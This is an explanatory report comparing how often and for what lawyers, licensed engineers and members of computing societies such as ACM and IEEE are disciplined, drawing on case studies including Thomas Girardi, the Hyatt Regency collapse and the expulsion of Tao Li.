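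The number of reports to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has barely changed since 2017/18, but it now investigates 1,763 a year, down from 6,027. It raised its threshold for opening an investigation partway through 2018/19. Strike-offs and suspensions have fallen from 104 to 57 since 2017/18, while warnings and fines have increased and enforcement costs have risen from £14.5 million to £23.4 million. The SRA may be sorting cases better, but its overseer, the Legal Services Board, decided to censure it publicly for failing to take all the steps it could have taken over SSB Group, New Law Journal reported. SSB, a firm that had brought thousands of "no win, no fee" claims over faulty wall insulation, collapsed in January 2024 owing £200 million, and opponents then pursued many of its clients for legal costs.

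Members of the public who disagree with the SRA can prosecute a solicitor before the tribunal themselves, but they have to gather their own evidence. They made 40 such applications in 2025, up from 13, according to the Law Gazette (2026). That was about a quarter of the 164 cases the tribunal received.

### What lawyers are disciplined for

The most common grievance against lawyers is neglect, such as missed deadlines, unfiled papers and unreturned calls. Neglect made up 25% of grievances in Illinois in 2024, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Highlights from the Illinois Attorney Registration Disciplinary Commission's 2024 Annual Report* (2025), which also lists incompetence, poor communication, billing disputes and mishandled trust funds. It was also the leading offence in Ohio's 2025 cases, at 20%. In Maryland, however, mishandling of client property ranked first, ahead of lack of diligence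 and poor communication, according to The Daily Record (2022).

Heavier penalties more often involve money or dishonesty. In England in 2025, the tribunal struck lawyers off more often than it imposed any other sanction, and its report lists dishonesty, the handling of client money and lack of candour as the year's main themes. Misuse of client money is also easier to police than neglect because it leaves records. California banks must tell the bar whenever a lawyer's trust account, which holds clients' money, lacks the funds to cover a payment.

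Criminal convictions are a small but variable category of cases. California opened 3,442 of them in fiscal 2020 and 303 in fiscal 2025. The 2020 figure was higher because the bar had made lawyers resubmit their fingerprints in 2019, and the checks turned up old convictions that nobody had reported to it.

Illness and addiction often contribute to these offences. A third of the lawyers Illinois disciplined in 2024 had a substance-abuse or mental-health problem that they disclosed or that commission staff knew about. The true share is probably higher because this figure counts only known cases.

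### Sole practitioners and large firms

Sole practitioners made up 60% of the lawyers sanctioned in Illinois in 2024. If they are as common there as in California, where they are 23% of active lawyers, they face sanctions at about five times the rate of other lawyers. The assumption is rough, but their rate would still be higher even if their share of Illinois lawyers were much larger than 23%.

It is less clear how much of the gap reflects worse conduct. In California, 41% of complaints against sole practitioners went on to investigation in 2024, more than twice the rate for lawyers in large firms or government, according to Davis Vanguard's *Structural Inequalities Persist in California Attorney Discipline Process* (2025). The State Bar's summary of the same study reports an average of about 35% and only "slightly higher" rates for sole practitioners, in-house lawyers and small firms. The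 two accounts may be compatible, since the average would be close to the sole practitioners' rate if most complaints were against them, but the bar's wording plays down the gap.

The type of work explains part of it. In many states, criminal and family cases produce the largest share of the grievances that agencies take up (Levin and Fortney, 2020, *Report to the Wisconsin Office of Lawyer Regulation*). Small practices do much of this work, and their clients may lose their liberty or their children and have little recourse except a complaint. A company unhappy with a large firm can withhold payment, hire another firm or sue. Large firms also have accounts departments to handle client money and colleagues who can cover for a lawyer who falls ill. Money for a defence matters too. In the California study, lawyers with counsel faced lower risks of discipline and milder penalties, although those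 who hire counsel may also have stronger cases.

Large firms are sometimes disciplined, usually for failures in their systems. In 2023/24 the English tribunal fined Clyde & Co, an international firm, £500,000 for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. Such cases are expensive to bring. Of the six that cost the SRA more than £100,000 that year, three, which together cost about £576,000, ended without any finding against the solicitor.

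### Thomas Girardi

Thomas Girardi, a well-off lawyer who ran the Los Angeles firm Girardi Keese, was famous for his part in the pollution case behind the film *Erin Brockovich*. In December 2020 another law firm accused him of stealing settlement money owed to families of people killed in the 2018 Lion Air crash. A federal judge in Chicago found that at least $2 million was missing and froze his assets, and his firm collapsed within weeks.

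The State Bar later disclosed that it had opened 205 matters against Girardi over about four decades, many of them about client money. It had never publicly disciplined him before the collapse. An outside law firm's report, released by the bar in 2023, described how he had used favours to cultivate bar officials and staff, and found that people with ties to him had handled some of the complaints. The California Supreme Court disbarred him in 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2024, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

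Unlike Farid Fata's patients, who could not tell that their treatment was wrong, Girardi's clients knew that they had not been paid, and they complained. California's disciplinary office closed the complaints one at a time, and some of its staff were Girardi's friends. His notoriety also seems to have worked in his favour for decades. At the American Bar Association's 2026 conference on professional responsibility, panellists agreed that a lawyer's notoriety should not affect the decision to pursue discipline, according to Bloomberg Law's *High-Profile Discipline Brings Unique Challenges* (2026).

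California responded with a Client Trust Account Protection Program, which began in fiscal 2023 and adds reporting requirements and training for lawyers who hold client money. Since August 2023 the state has also required lawyers to report certain serious misconduct by colleagues, as most other states already did. Bank reports of overdrawn trust accounts fell from 1,402 in fiscal 2023 to 738 in 2025, which the bar credits partly to the program. The drop is decent evidence of better bookkeeping but weaker evidence of less deliberate theft, because a lawyer who pays old clients with new clients' settlements can avoid overdrawing the account for years.

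Another California policy may have the opposite effect. Since 2020 the bar has removed from view complaints that closed without discipline once they are more than five years old. The aim was fairness, since Black and Latino men had accumulated more complaints and faced more investigation. The share of Black male lawyers with ten or more visible complaints fell from 45% to 11%. But nearly all the complaints against Girardi had closed without discipline. A similar pattern will be harder to see unless someone checks the archive when a new complaint about client money arrives.

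### When the public is the victim

A client who loses money has a reason to complain and the documents to prove it, but a client whose lawyer does exactly what they want has neither, even if other people suffer as a result.

In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its authoritative legal advice, approved harsh CIA interrogation methods, including waterboarding. John Yoo drafted most of the advice and Jay Bybee signed it. In one memo, the office interpreted the criminal ban on torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. That memo leaked to the public in June 2004, and the department soon withdrew it.

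After investigating for about five years, the department's ethics office concluded in 2009 that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of his duty to give candid, independent advice. It planned to refer both men to their state disciplinary authorities. David Margolis, a senior career official with the power to review the findings, overruled it in January 2010. He held that both had shown "poor judgment", which is not misconduct under the department's rules, and that the ethics office had not measured them against a clear and unambiguous standard. The department made no referral, and no licensing authority has disciplined either man. Bybee had become a federal appeals judge in 2003, and Yoo returned to teaching law at Berkeley.

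Margolis had a point about standards, since the rules on lying to a court are precise but those on how fairly a legal opinion must treat opposing arguments are not. But his decision kept the matter inside the Justice Department, whose lawyers had given the advice. A 1998 federal statute makes the department's lawyers subject to state ethics rules, so a state body could in principle have judged the matter, though without a complaining client and with much of the evidence secret.

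The lawyers who tried to overturn the 2020 presidential election have fared differently:

| Lawyer | Conduct at issue | Action by disciplinary authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Rudy Giuliani | False claims of fraud to courts, legislators and the public | New York suspended him in June 2021 and disbarred him in July 2024; Washington, D.C. disbarred him in September 2024 |
| Kenneth Chesebro | Guilty plea in Georgia over the false-elector plan | New York suspended him in 2024 and disbarred him in June 2025 |
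| Jenna Ellis | False public statements, then a guilty plea in Georgia | Colorado censured her in 2023 and suspended her for three years in 2024 |
| John Eastman | False claims, and the plan for the vice president to reject or delay electoral votes | A California judge recommended disbarment in March 2024, barring him from practice there meanwhile; a review panel agreed in June 2025, leaving the final order to the state supreme court |
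| Jeffrey Clark | Draft Justice Department letter falsely suggesting that it had found serious problems with Georgia's vote | The D.C. board recommended disbarment in July 2025, leaving the final order to the District's highest court |
| Sidney Powell | Court filings alleging fraud | A Texas judge dismissed the case in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2024 |

In November 2025 President Trump pardoned all six, but a federal pardon does not restore a state licence.

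Outsiders, rather than wronged clients, filed many of the complaints. Advocacy groups such as The 65 Project based theirs on public records, and about 30 American jurisdictions accept such complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Attorney Discipline Moves Into Public Eye* (2025). Giuliani's false statements were in court transcripts and on television, so New York's court could suspend him within eight months of the election without a full hearing. He argued that the First Amendment protected him, but the court said it does not protect a lawyer's knowing falsehoods on a client's behalf.

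The cases moved more slowly when the conduct was less public or the lawyer held office. Clark's letter never went out because his superiors refused to sign it, so disciplinary counsel had to prove attempted dishonesty, mostly through the testimony of other officials. Clark also delayed the case by months by trying to move it to federal court. In Texas, the state supreme court ruled in December 2024 that the separation of powers barred disciplining the attorney general's first assistant over a lawsuit challenging other states' election results. The state bar then dropped its parallel case against the attorney general, Ken Paxton.

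These delays look less unusual beside Bradshaw's nine years in an ordinary client case, because contested discipline is slow whoever the victim is. The election cases differed from the interrogation memos in that the false statements were on the record, precise rules covered them, and the complaints went to bodies outside the lawyers' employer.

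## Licensed engineers: what the licensing boards punish

Engineering boards penalise between about 0.05 and 0.5 licensees per 1,000 each year, even counting reprimands and other mild penalties. American courts publicly discipline 2.28 lawyers per 1,000. Much of the boards' work is stopping unlicensed people from calling themselves engineers or approving drawings. Few cases involve engineering that hurt someone.

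### Rates in seven states and provinces

Each American state has a board that licenses engineers, often together with surveyors. In Canada, the provinces give this power to bodies that engineers largely run. They count here as licensing boards because they can take away the right to practise.

| Board and period | Licensees | Complaints | Penalties | Penalties per 1,000 per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
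| Florida, 2024–25 | 71,567 | 192 | 14 | 0.20 |
| Texas, one quarterly meeting, 2025 | over 70,000 | hundreds a year | 4 | about 0.2 |
| California, 2025–26 | about 100,000 | 449 investigations completed | 29 | about 0.3 |
| Alabama, 2025 | 18,844 | – | 3 | 0.16 |
| Ontario, 2025 | 91,456 | 124 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Alberta, 2025 | about 75,000 | 127 | 20 | about 0.3 |
| British Columbia, 2024–25 | about 48,000 | 119 investigations opened | 23 | about 0.5 |

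Florida has the clearest record. The Florida Engineers Management Corporation, a nonprofit that investigates and prosecutes for the state's board, reports 14 final orders against engineers in the year to June 2025. The Florida Senate gives the number of active licensed engineers. The Texas rate is rougher because it is based on one quarterly meeting, recorded in TBPELS's *Minutes* (2025), at which the Texas board approved orders against four engineers, and it assumes that the other three quarters were similar.

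The licensee counts for California and Alberta are round estimates. British Columbia's is calculated from *AGM Notes Increase in Registrant Base*, in which the province's regulator, EGBC, reports adding 2,283 professionals and 268 firms, a rise of 5.3%. All three also license geologists or other geoscientists, and California's total includes surveyors too.

Ontario's rate depends heavily on what counts as a penalty. According to PEO's *Annual Review 2025* (2026), a committee of the province's regulator disposed of 93 complaints that year. It sent 10 to a discipline hearing, closed 64 without action and took milder action on 19. Counting those 19 as penalties would raise the rate from 0.05 to 0.26.

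Few engineers lose the right to work. Florida suspended two in the year and revoked no licences, a rate of 0.03 per 1,000, or about a fortieth of the rate of serious action against American doctors. California is stricter. BPELSG's *Bulletin* (2025), from the state's board for engineers, surveyors and geologists, lists 15 formal decisions for January to June 2025. The board revoked three licences, accepted the surrender of one, issued one reproval, and put ten people on probation with their revocations on hold. BPELSG's *Bulletin* (2026) lists eight decisions for April to June 2026, five of them outright revocations. Together, that is nine licences lost in the nine months covered, or roughly 0.12 per 1,000 a year. The rate may soon drop, because the board sent only 17 cases for formal discipline in 2025–26, down from 43 the year before, although it completed more investigations.

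These rates are low mainly because few people complain about engineers. Florida received 2.7 complaints per 1,000 engineers, some of them about people without a licence, and Ontario received 1.4. The rate per 1,000 was 66 for American lawyers in 2018 and 33 for British doctors in 2025. A complaint about an engineer is at least as likely to lead to a penalty as one about an American lawyer. Dividing the year's penalties by its complaints gives 4% in Ontario, 7% in Florida and 16% in Alberta, compared with about 3.5% for American lawyers. These percentages mix cases from different years, but the difference in complaint rates is far too big for that to change the conclusion.

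A probable reason is that patients and legal clients know who treated or represented them. People who drive over a bridge rarely know who designed it, and they cannot see a weak connection. An engineer's client is often a company or a public agency, which has better remedies than a complaint, as do the corporate clients of large law firms.

### What the cases are about

Ontario's engineering regulator, PEO, opened 387 files on unlicensed practice in 2025, three times the number of complaints it received about its own licensees. Its staff started about 60% of these files. Three-quarters concerned only the use of a title such as "engineer", and fewer than a quarter concerned actual engineering work. A court sent one repeat offender to jail for 14 days. By September, PEO's median unlicensed-practice case took 58 days. A complaint about a licensed engineer took an average of 634 days to investigate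 and process.

Alabama's priorities look similar. Of the 24 formal actions in Alabama BELS's *FY2025 Annual Report* (2025), 17 appear to be against engineering companies without the required authorisation and three against engineers.

The best case-by-case record is the list in the Florida Engineers Management Corporation's *4th Quarter Report*, which describes the allegation in every case that its staff worked on between April and June 2025. The 43 oldest cases divide roughly as follows:

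- 15 allege unlicensed practice, including two in which someone used the seal of a dead engineer.
- 13 allege deficient engineering, mostly in plans or reports that an engineer had sealed.
- Eight concern money or unfinished work, such as an engineer who took payment and produced no plans.
- Seven allege something else, including one missed course and one unsealed report.

An engineer's seal, a stamp or digital signature, certifies responsibility for a document, so boards police its use closely. Old cases probably overstate how common unlicensed practice is, since many of those files stay open only until the accused person signs an affidavit. Eight of the 48 new complaints that quarter concerned unlicensed people or firms. Only one of the 43 old cases mentions a structure that failed, a seawall. The board received that complaint in February 2023, and the panel that decides whether to bring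 charges was due to consider it in September 2025.

California handles most lesser breaches by citation, usually a fine. In the first half of 2025 it issued 41 citations to licensees, but only 16 involved breaches of the engineers' statute. Eight of those 16 included a breach of the section that requires a written contract with the client, and three included a breach of the section on signing and sealing civil engineering documents. No fine exceeded $5,000. Texas also disciplines engineers for technical breaches. According to TBPELS's *May 21, 2026, Board Meeting Disciplinary & Administrative Actions* (2026), the board reprimanded an engineer who had not reported a criminal conviction within 30 days, and acted against another who had released drawings without marking them as preliminary.

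Discipline counts seldom include missed training. About a tenth of Ontario's engineers are not taking part in the province's compulsory professional development programme, and the council of Professional Engineers Ontario has told staff to contact them and eventually suspend those who still do not comply. Suspending all the non-participants would mean about 9,000 suspensions, compared with five disciplinary decisions in 2025.

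Between a fifth and a third of cases seem to concern the quality of engineering work. The share is 30% in the old Florida cases, and in Ontario 21% of active investigations concern technical competence or negligence. APEGA, which regulates Alberta's engineers and geoscientists, received 127 complaints in 2025, and about a quarter of them appear to allege unskilled practice. It decided in 2024 to prioritize such complaints because they may pose a greater risk to the public. But poor work is not always dangerous, since a building department may stop a plan with missing details before anything is built.

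### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways suspended above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell during a crowded dance. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 200.

One walkway hung directly below the other. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway's beams and down to the lower walkway, so each walkway's beams passed only their own load to the rods. The steel fabricator proposed two sets of shorter rods instead, one to hang the upper walkway from the ceiling and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. This was easier to build, but the upper walkway's connections now had to carry both walkways, twice the intended load. Federal investigators found that even the original connection could bear only about 60% of the load that the city's building code required, and the connection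 as built could bear about 30%.

Jack Gillum was the engineer of record, the person who seals a design and is responsible for it, and Daniel Duncan managed the project at his firm. The firm reviewed and stamped the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the new connection would hold. After part of the lobby's roof collapsed during construction in 1979, the firm undertook to check the steel connections there but still missed the fault.

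Prosecutors found no evidence of a crime. The Missouri licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984, more than two and a half years after the collapse. The engineers argued that the fabricator customarily designed such connections. After a 26-week hearing, an administrative judge rejected that argument in November 1985 and found the engineers grossly negligent. In January 1986 the board revoked both men's licences and the firm's authority to practise in the state. A Missouri appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

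The American Society of Civil Engineers suspended Gillum's membership for three years. It held him responsible for his firm's work but did not find gross negligence. The National Society of Professional Engineers' Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on ethical questions but does not discipline anyone, so it could not have punished either man.

Discipline worked in this case largely because the usual obstacles were missing. The board did not need a complaint to learn of the failure, a federal laboratory had already found its cause, and Gillum's seal established who was responsible. The process still took four and a half years, and the board acted only after the deaths. The drawings already showed the fault in 1979, but nobody complained then.

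### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge at Florida International University, near Miami, collapsed onto a busy road before it had opened, killing six people. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot penalise anyone, concluded in 2019 that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the loads on a critical connection and the connection's strength. The independent reviewer, Louis Berger, did not catch the errors.

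Large cracks had appeared before the collapse. FIGG's engineer of record left a state official a voicemail about them two days beforehand, saying he saw no safety problem. The road stayed open while a crew tightened steel rods inside the damaged part of the bridge.

The best-documented sanction was against the firm, FIGG. The Federal Highway Administration suspended it from federally funded work in 2020 and later barred it until 2029. Because FIGG depends on public bridge contracts, losing this work could well cost it more than any fine from a licensing board.

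It is much harder to tell what happened to the individual engineers. Florida's board had the power to discipline them, since bridge designers need a licence. It reported no revoked or surrendered licences in 2024–25, but those totals don't cover earlier years. The oldest case its staff were still handling in spring 2025 dated from December 2020, so a complaint made soon after the collapse would already have been closed. Readers also can't tell from an annual total of two suspensions or five probations whether any of them involved a fatal bridge collapse. Boards would have to report discipline by incident for the public to judge how they respond to disasters.

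### Volkswagen and Boeing

Engineers who design manufactured products usually don't seal any documents, and the industrial exemption in many states lets them work without a licence. When their products cause harm, prosecutors, product regulators and civil courts handle the case.

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls up during a test and down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. US authorities exposed the scheme in September 2015. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

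American courts also imprisoned two employees that year. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, received 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, who managed the company's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years. A German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers in May 2025 and sent two to prison. No licensing board is known to have acted against anyone involved.

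The harm to people was worse in Boeing's case, but the result was weaker. Software on the 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Bad readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people. The first was the Lion Air crash off Indonesia in October 2018, whose victims' families Thomas Girardi later stole from, and the second was in Ethiopia in March 2019.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. They accused him of deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration about the software, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing avoided trial through a $2.5 billion agreement in 2021. The Justice Department later decided the company had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department then settled without a conviction, and the judge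 dismissed the charge in November 2025. Again, no licensing board is known to have disciplined any engineer.

Prosecutors could charge Volkswagen's engineers because they had knowingly helped to deceive a regulator, which is a crime. The Boeing prosecution also depended on deception. In neither case was an individual engineer judged on whether their work was competent, as Gillum and Duncan were by the Missouri board. Relying on one sensor for a system that could overpower a pilot is much the same kind of design decision as approving an unchecked connection. An engineer who made such a decision honestly but negligently would probably have committed no crime, and an unlicensed engineer would have had no licence to lose.

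### Quebec after the corruption scandals

Quebec shows how much a board's activity can change when politicians and the public demand it. From about 2009, news reports alleged that construction and engineering firms were fixing the prices of public contracts and paying political parties for work. In 2011, the provincial government set up a public inquiry under Judge France Charbonneau, and engineers were among the witnesses.

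Quebec's engineering regulator, the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, had begun adding resources before the inquiry existed. Its statement *Allégations de malversation*, which called for a public inquiry, announced extra money for the office of its syndic, the official who investigates engineers and brings charges. Calls to the regulator's ethics line passed 1,200 in 2013, over 15% more than in 2012.

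The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec announced charges against six engineers and one former member over collusion in the Gatineau region (*Collusion*, 2014). It reported that its investigators had about 100 other collusion or corruption cases open, and about 400 more on illegal political contributions. The Ordre had roughly 60,000 members at the time, so this was about eight open investigations per 1,000 engineers. By comparison, Ontario received 1.4 complaints per 1,000 in all of 2025.

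Quebec's engineers were probably not behaving worse in 2014 than five years earlier. Investigators were mostly pursuing old conduct that the regulator had failed to discover or pursue when it happened. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between states, because it concerns the same profession in the same place. However, it is evidence about investigations and charges more than about penalties, and much of the surge concerned political donations, which have little to do with structural safety.

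Investigations were slow to produce penalties. The Ordre explained that the syndic could not present testimony from the inquiry to the disciplinary council and had to gather separate evidence for each case. In one round of charges, the syndic's office filed 20 complaints against five engineers.

The extra work also strained the regulator, which depends on its members' fees. The Quebec government put it under trusteeship from 2016 to 2019, partly because of its weak finances. The syndic's office has a budget of about C$6.9 million for 2026–27, according to Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's *Consultation sur le montant de la cotisation annuelle* (2026). The regulator plans to spend more, about C$11.6 million, on professional inspection, in which it checks engineers' work without waiting for a complaint. Inspection may be the better use of the money in a profession that attracts so few complaints.

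## Engineering and computing societies: what ACM, IEEE and others punish

Professional societies punish few members, and the cases they disclose mostly concern plagiarism, rigged peer review and harassment. ACM has over 100,000 members and receives five to ten complaints a year under its code of ethics. Neither ACM nor IEEE is known to have punished a member for harm done by a product the member built at work, but both keep most cases confidential, so there may be punishments they have not disclosed.

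### Complaints to ACM

In 2021 ACM set up a committee to consider how much it should disclose about its cases. In March 2023 the committee gave rough yearly totals in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine:

| Rules | Complaints a year | Complaints that ACM can investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Publication policies | about 100 | about 35 |
| Harassment policy | 10–15 | 5–10 |
| Code of ethics | 5–10 | 2–5 |

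The last column leaves out complaints that fall outside the rules or lack enough evidence. The harassment and code totals start in 2018, when ACM adopted its harassment policy and last updated its code.

ACM receives five to ten code complaints a year among 100,000 members, or 0.05 to 0.1 per 1,000. Ontario's engineers drew 1.4 complaints per 1,000 in 2025, and American lawyers drew 66 per 1,000 in 2018. If every code investigation ended in a penalty, ACM would penalise at most 0.05 members per 1,000 a year, the same as the lowest rate found among the engineering boards.

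The committee reports 2–5 code investigations a year in the text but 5–10 in a table in the print version, which ACM SIGARCH hosts. The table's title refers to complaint submissions, so the higher figure is probably the number of complaints, repeated by mistake. By either figure, ACM investigates no more than ten code cases a year.

Volunteers do much of this work. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* lists "dozens of meetings" about complaints in the year to June 2024 but does not give the number of complaints. As far as the committee knew, four of its 21 members worked in industry. That mix suits a body that mostly judges conduct at academic conferences, but it would give the committee little industry experience to draw on in deciding whether a company's engineer had been negligent.

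### Plagiarism and peer review

ACM publishes a much fuller record of its publication cases. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* counts 376 complaints from fiscal year 2017 to 2025. ACM dismissed 95 as out of scope or without enough evidence, found a violation in 115 and found none in 68. The other 98 were still open.

Most of the open cases are recent, and 71 of the 82 complaints from fiscal 2025 are still open, so older years better show how complaints end. ACM received 192 complaints from fiscal 2017 to 2022, and all but four are closed. It found a violation in 80 of the 192, or 42%. Among American lawyers, the number of people publicly disciplined is about 3.5% of the number of complaints.

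This difference probably comes from the kinds of complaints each body receives and has little to do with strictness. Plagiarism is usually easy to prove, because anyone can compare the two papers, and conferences run submissions through software that finds copied text. The people who complain are often editors and reviewers who know the rules, whereas an unhappy legal client may have lost a case that no lawyer could have won. ACM also resolves publication cases faster, in an average of 7.7 months, compared with 634 days (about 21 months) for a complaint about an Ontario engineer.

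ACM's two sources give very different numbers for the publication complaints it receives. The magazine article gives "approximately 100" a year, about three times the average of 33 in the itemised record for fiscal 2017 to 2023, when the yearly number ranged from 13 to 58. The article's figure may include queries and reports that ACM turned away before logging them, though the itemised record has its own column for dismissed complaints. The figures for investigations are much closer, at 20–30 a year in the print version of the article and about 21 a year in the itemised record for fiscal 2017 to 2022. The itemised figures are safer to use.

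Complaints to ACM rose from 15 in fiscal 2017 to 82 in fiscal 2025. Sixty-two of the 2025 complaints alleged authorship violations, a category that includes plagiarism, and 14 alleged violations of peer review. Three alleged falsified research or other research misconduct, two alleged coercion, harassment or retaliation, and one alleged a conflict of interest. ACM had so far upheld only two of the 82.

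ACM also describes some of the cases in which it found a violation. Its penalties run from a Level I warning to Level V:

| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Signing reviews that should have been anonymous | Warning |
| Reusing about 25% of the text of an earlier paper without citing it | Level II penalty; paper rejected |
| Sending nearly identical papers to a conference and a journal | Level III penalty; one-year ban |
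| Failing to supervise students who submitted AI-generated citations without checking them | One-year ban for the professor |
| Using ideas from an unpublished paper under review | Two-year ban |
| Repeatedly submitting papers the person had reviewed as their own work | Level V penalty; five-year ban |
| Adding citations to the organisers' own work, in a scheme affecting over 100 papers | 25-year ban for the main offender |

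A banned person cannot contribute to any ACM publication or conference. ACM chose these examples, so they may not be typical, but they show that its penalties can be severe, since a 25-year ban would last the rest of most academics' careers. ACM punished the professor for carelessly supervising work on a list of references, much as a licensing board holds the engineer who sealed a drawing responsible for a subordinate's mistake.

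### The expulsion of Tao Li

The best-documented case under ACM's code of ethics also concerned peer review. In June 2021 ACM's council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. According to Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles*, ACM and IEEE had both received complaints about his conduct at two computer architecture conferences. They formed a joint committee in early 2020 and hired professional investigators.

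The investigators found that Li had given a graduate student the names and scores of the reviewers of the student's paper. He had the student draft favourable comments and passed them to the reviewers, who in two instances posted the student's text. ACM also found that Li had coerced the student into publishing after the student raised concerns that the results were wrong or falsified. It banned him from its publications until 2036. ACM described the evidence as clear and convincing, a higher standard than its procedure required in 2022.

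ACM's policy generally prevents the ethics committee from commenting, so the council had to order an exception before the committee could explain the case. In what appears to be the same investigation, ACM uncovered a ring of people who had colluded in peer review. It named only one, sanctioned the others privately, and in some cases told their employers. A count of named expulsions therefore misses some of ACM's penalties.

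ACM keeps a database of people under sanction and checks it when someone seeks a role such as author, reviewer or conference organiser. In nearly a year it ran close to 400,000 checks and never found a banned person trying to take a role the ban covered. ACM considers this good evidence that people comply voluntarily, though one would expect the same result if the database held very few names.

### ACM at the doctors' rate

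At the American medical boards' rate of 0.81 serious actions per 1,000 licensees, a society with 100,000 members would take 81 a year. Because ACM's membership counts people rather than licences, the rate per physician is a fairer comparison, and it gives about 115 a year.

ACM could not reach either number by being stricter, because even if it expelled the subject of every code complaint it received, it would expel five to ten people a year. To reach 81 penalties while penalising the same share of complaints as American lawyers' disciplinary bodies, it would need about 2,300 code complaints a year. If it penalised 16% of complaints, as Alberta's engineering regulator does, it would still need about 500. Licensed engineers also draw too few complaints, but ACM's shortage is far more severe.

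The comparison doesn't show whether programmers behave better than doctors, because many of the doctors' cases involve prescribing, drug use or sexual contact with patients, which have no close equivalent in most computing jobs. Computing professionals, like engineers, rarely meet the people their work could harm.

The penalties are not equivalent either. No ACM penalty limits the right to work, so ACM takes no serious actions in any year by the definition used for doctors, and the 81 has no true counterpart. The closest equivalent is a long publication ban on an academic, who needs to publish to keep working, though the same ban would hardly affect a programmer at a company.

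ACM looks much more active if all its cases are counted. It has found violations in 24 of the publication complaints it received in fiscal 2024. If every harassment and code investigation also ended in a penalty, the total would be around 40 a year, or 0.4 per 1,000 members, near the top of the range for the engineering boards. That is a generous estimate, and the rate is per member even though some penalised authors may not belong to ACM. Still, ACM clearly runs a working disciplinary system where it owns the venue, can see the evidence and has something to withhold.

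### IEEE

IEEE is about four times the size of ACM, with over 400,000 members in 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*. If it disciplined members at the rate American medical boards discipline doctors, it would take about 325 serious actions a year. It does not appear to publish yearly counts of complaints, investigations or penalties, so outsiders can't calculate its actual rate.

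IEEE's bylaws (2022) provide for expulsion, suspension, loss of a membership grade and censure, and the board of directors makes the final decision. IEEE sometimes announces a sanction to its members. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* reports that the board suspended Peng Zhang, a senior member and university academic, for five years. He breached Section II, Subsection 8 of the IEEE code of ethics, which forbids harassment, including sexual harassment and bullying. The notice does not describe what he did.

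A hearing board found that Zhang had breached the code. The directors upheld the finding, chose the penalty and then decided separately to tell the members. IEEE can therefore suspend someone without announcing it, so there may be more penalties than published notices. IEEE promises strict confidentiality in the guide to its phone and web service for complaints. It does not tell even the person who made a report the outcome of the review.

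IEEE does not review complaints about members' ordinary work. It accepts reports only about its own "business and activities", not about any other organisation, "including the employers of members". It advises members with a concern about their employer to find a lawyer or consult the employer. Anyone with personal knowledge of a breach can use the reporting line, but the breach must arise from the accused person's involvement with IEEE.

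The reporting line offers more than 30 categories of complaint. Nearly all concern IEEE's conferences, publications, standards, finances, staff or local branches, and one is for plagiarism involving AI-generated text. Serious breaches of the code of ethics have their own category, which in principle could include building something dangerous. But the line accepts only complaints about IEEE's own activities, even when they name an individual member rather than an employer. It could therefore take a complaint that an engineer reused text from an old paper, but probably not one that an engineer knowingly shipped an unsafe medical device.

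This fits poorly with the code. *IEEE Code of Ethics*, as reproduced by Idaho State University, opens by recognising the importance of members' technologies "in affecting the quality of life throughout the world", and its first commitment is to put public safety first and disclose dangers promptly. Most of the technology that members build belongs to their employers, so that commitment, the code's most important, mainly governs conduct that IEEE's complaint system will not examine.

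The restriction may date back further. In ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, a member recalls finding that the ethics committee's operations manual kept it out of conflicts between employees and employers. The member could not tell whether the clause covered only collective bargaining or also ethical disputes. But IEEE's board did back a member, Virginia Edgerton, in an ethics case in 1979, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*.

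IEEE has strengthened enforcement within these limits. A revised process that took effect in April 2021 gave members a single place to report misconduct (The Institute, *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations*, 2021). In October 2026 IEEE retracted about 1,400 papers after an outside study pointed to irregularities (Research Information, *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*, 2026). IEEE puts that at less than 0.06% of its conference papers over six years. Retractions apply to papers, and the announcement mentioned no action against any author, so it is unclear how many people were penalised, if any.

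### British and other societies

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British society with about 150,000 members, publishes the suspensions and expulsions that its disciplinary panel orders. In October 2025 IET's *Disciplinary Panel Decisions* listed only one case, a member's expulsion a year earlier. The notice gives the member's name and the date but not the reason. It describes the person as "formerly" a Chartered Engineer, which suggests that the member also lost that professional title. Losing the title is a heavier penalty than losing ACM membership because some employers value it, but most engineering work in Britain doesn't require it.

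The British Computer Society, now called BCS, has its own code of conduct and can expel members. Wolf lists a project begun in June 2024 to work with BCS on possibly adopting ACM's code instead. The International Federation for Information Processing, an umbrella body for computing societies, had already adopted ACM's code. Sharing a code may help these societies agree on what counts as misconduct, but ACM's enforcement procedure would still cover only people who belong to ACM or one of its special interest groups.

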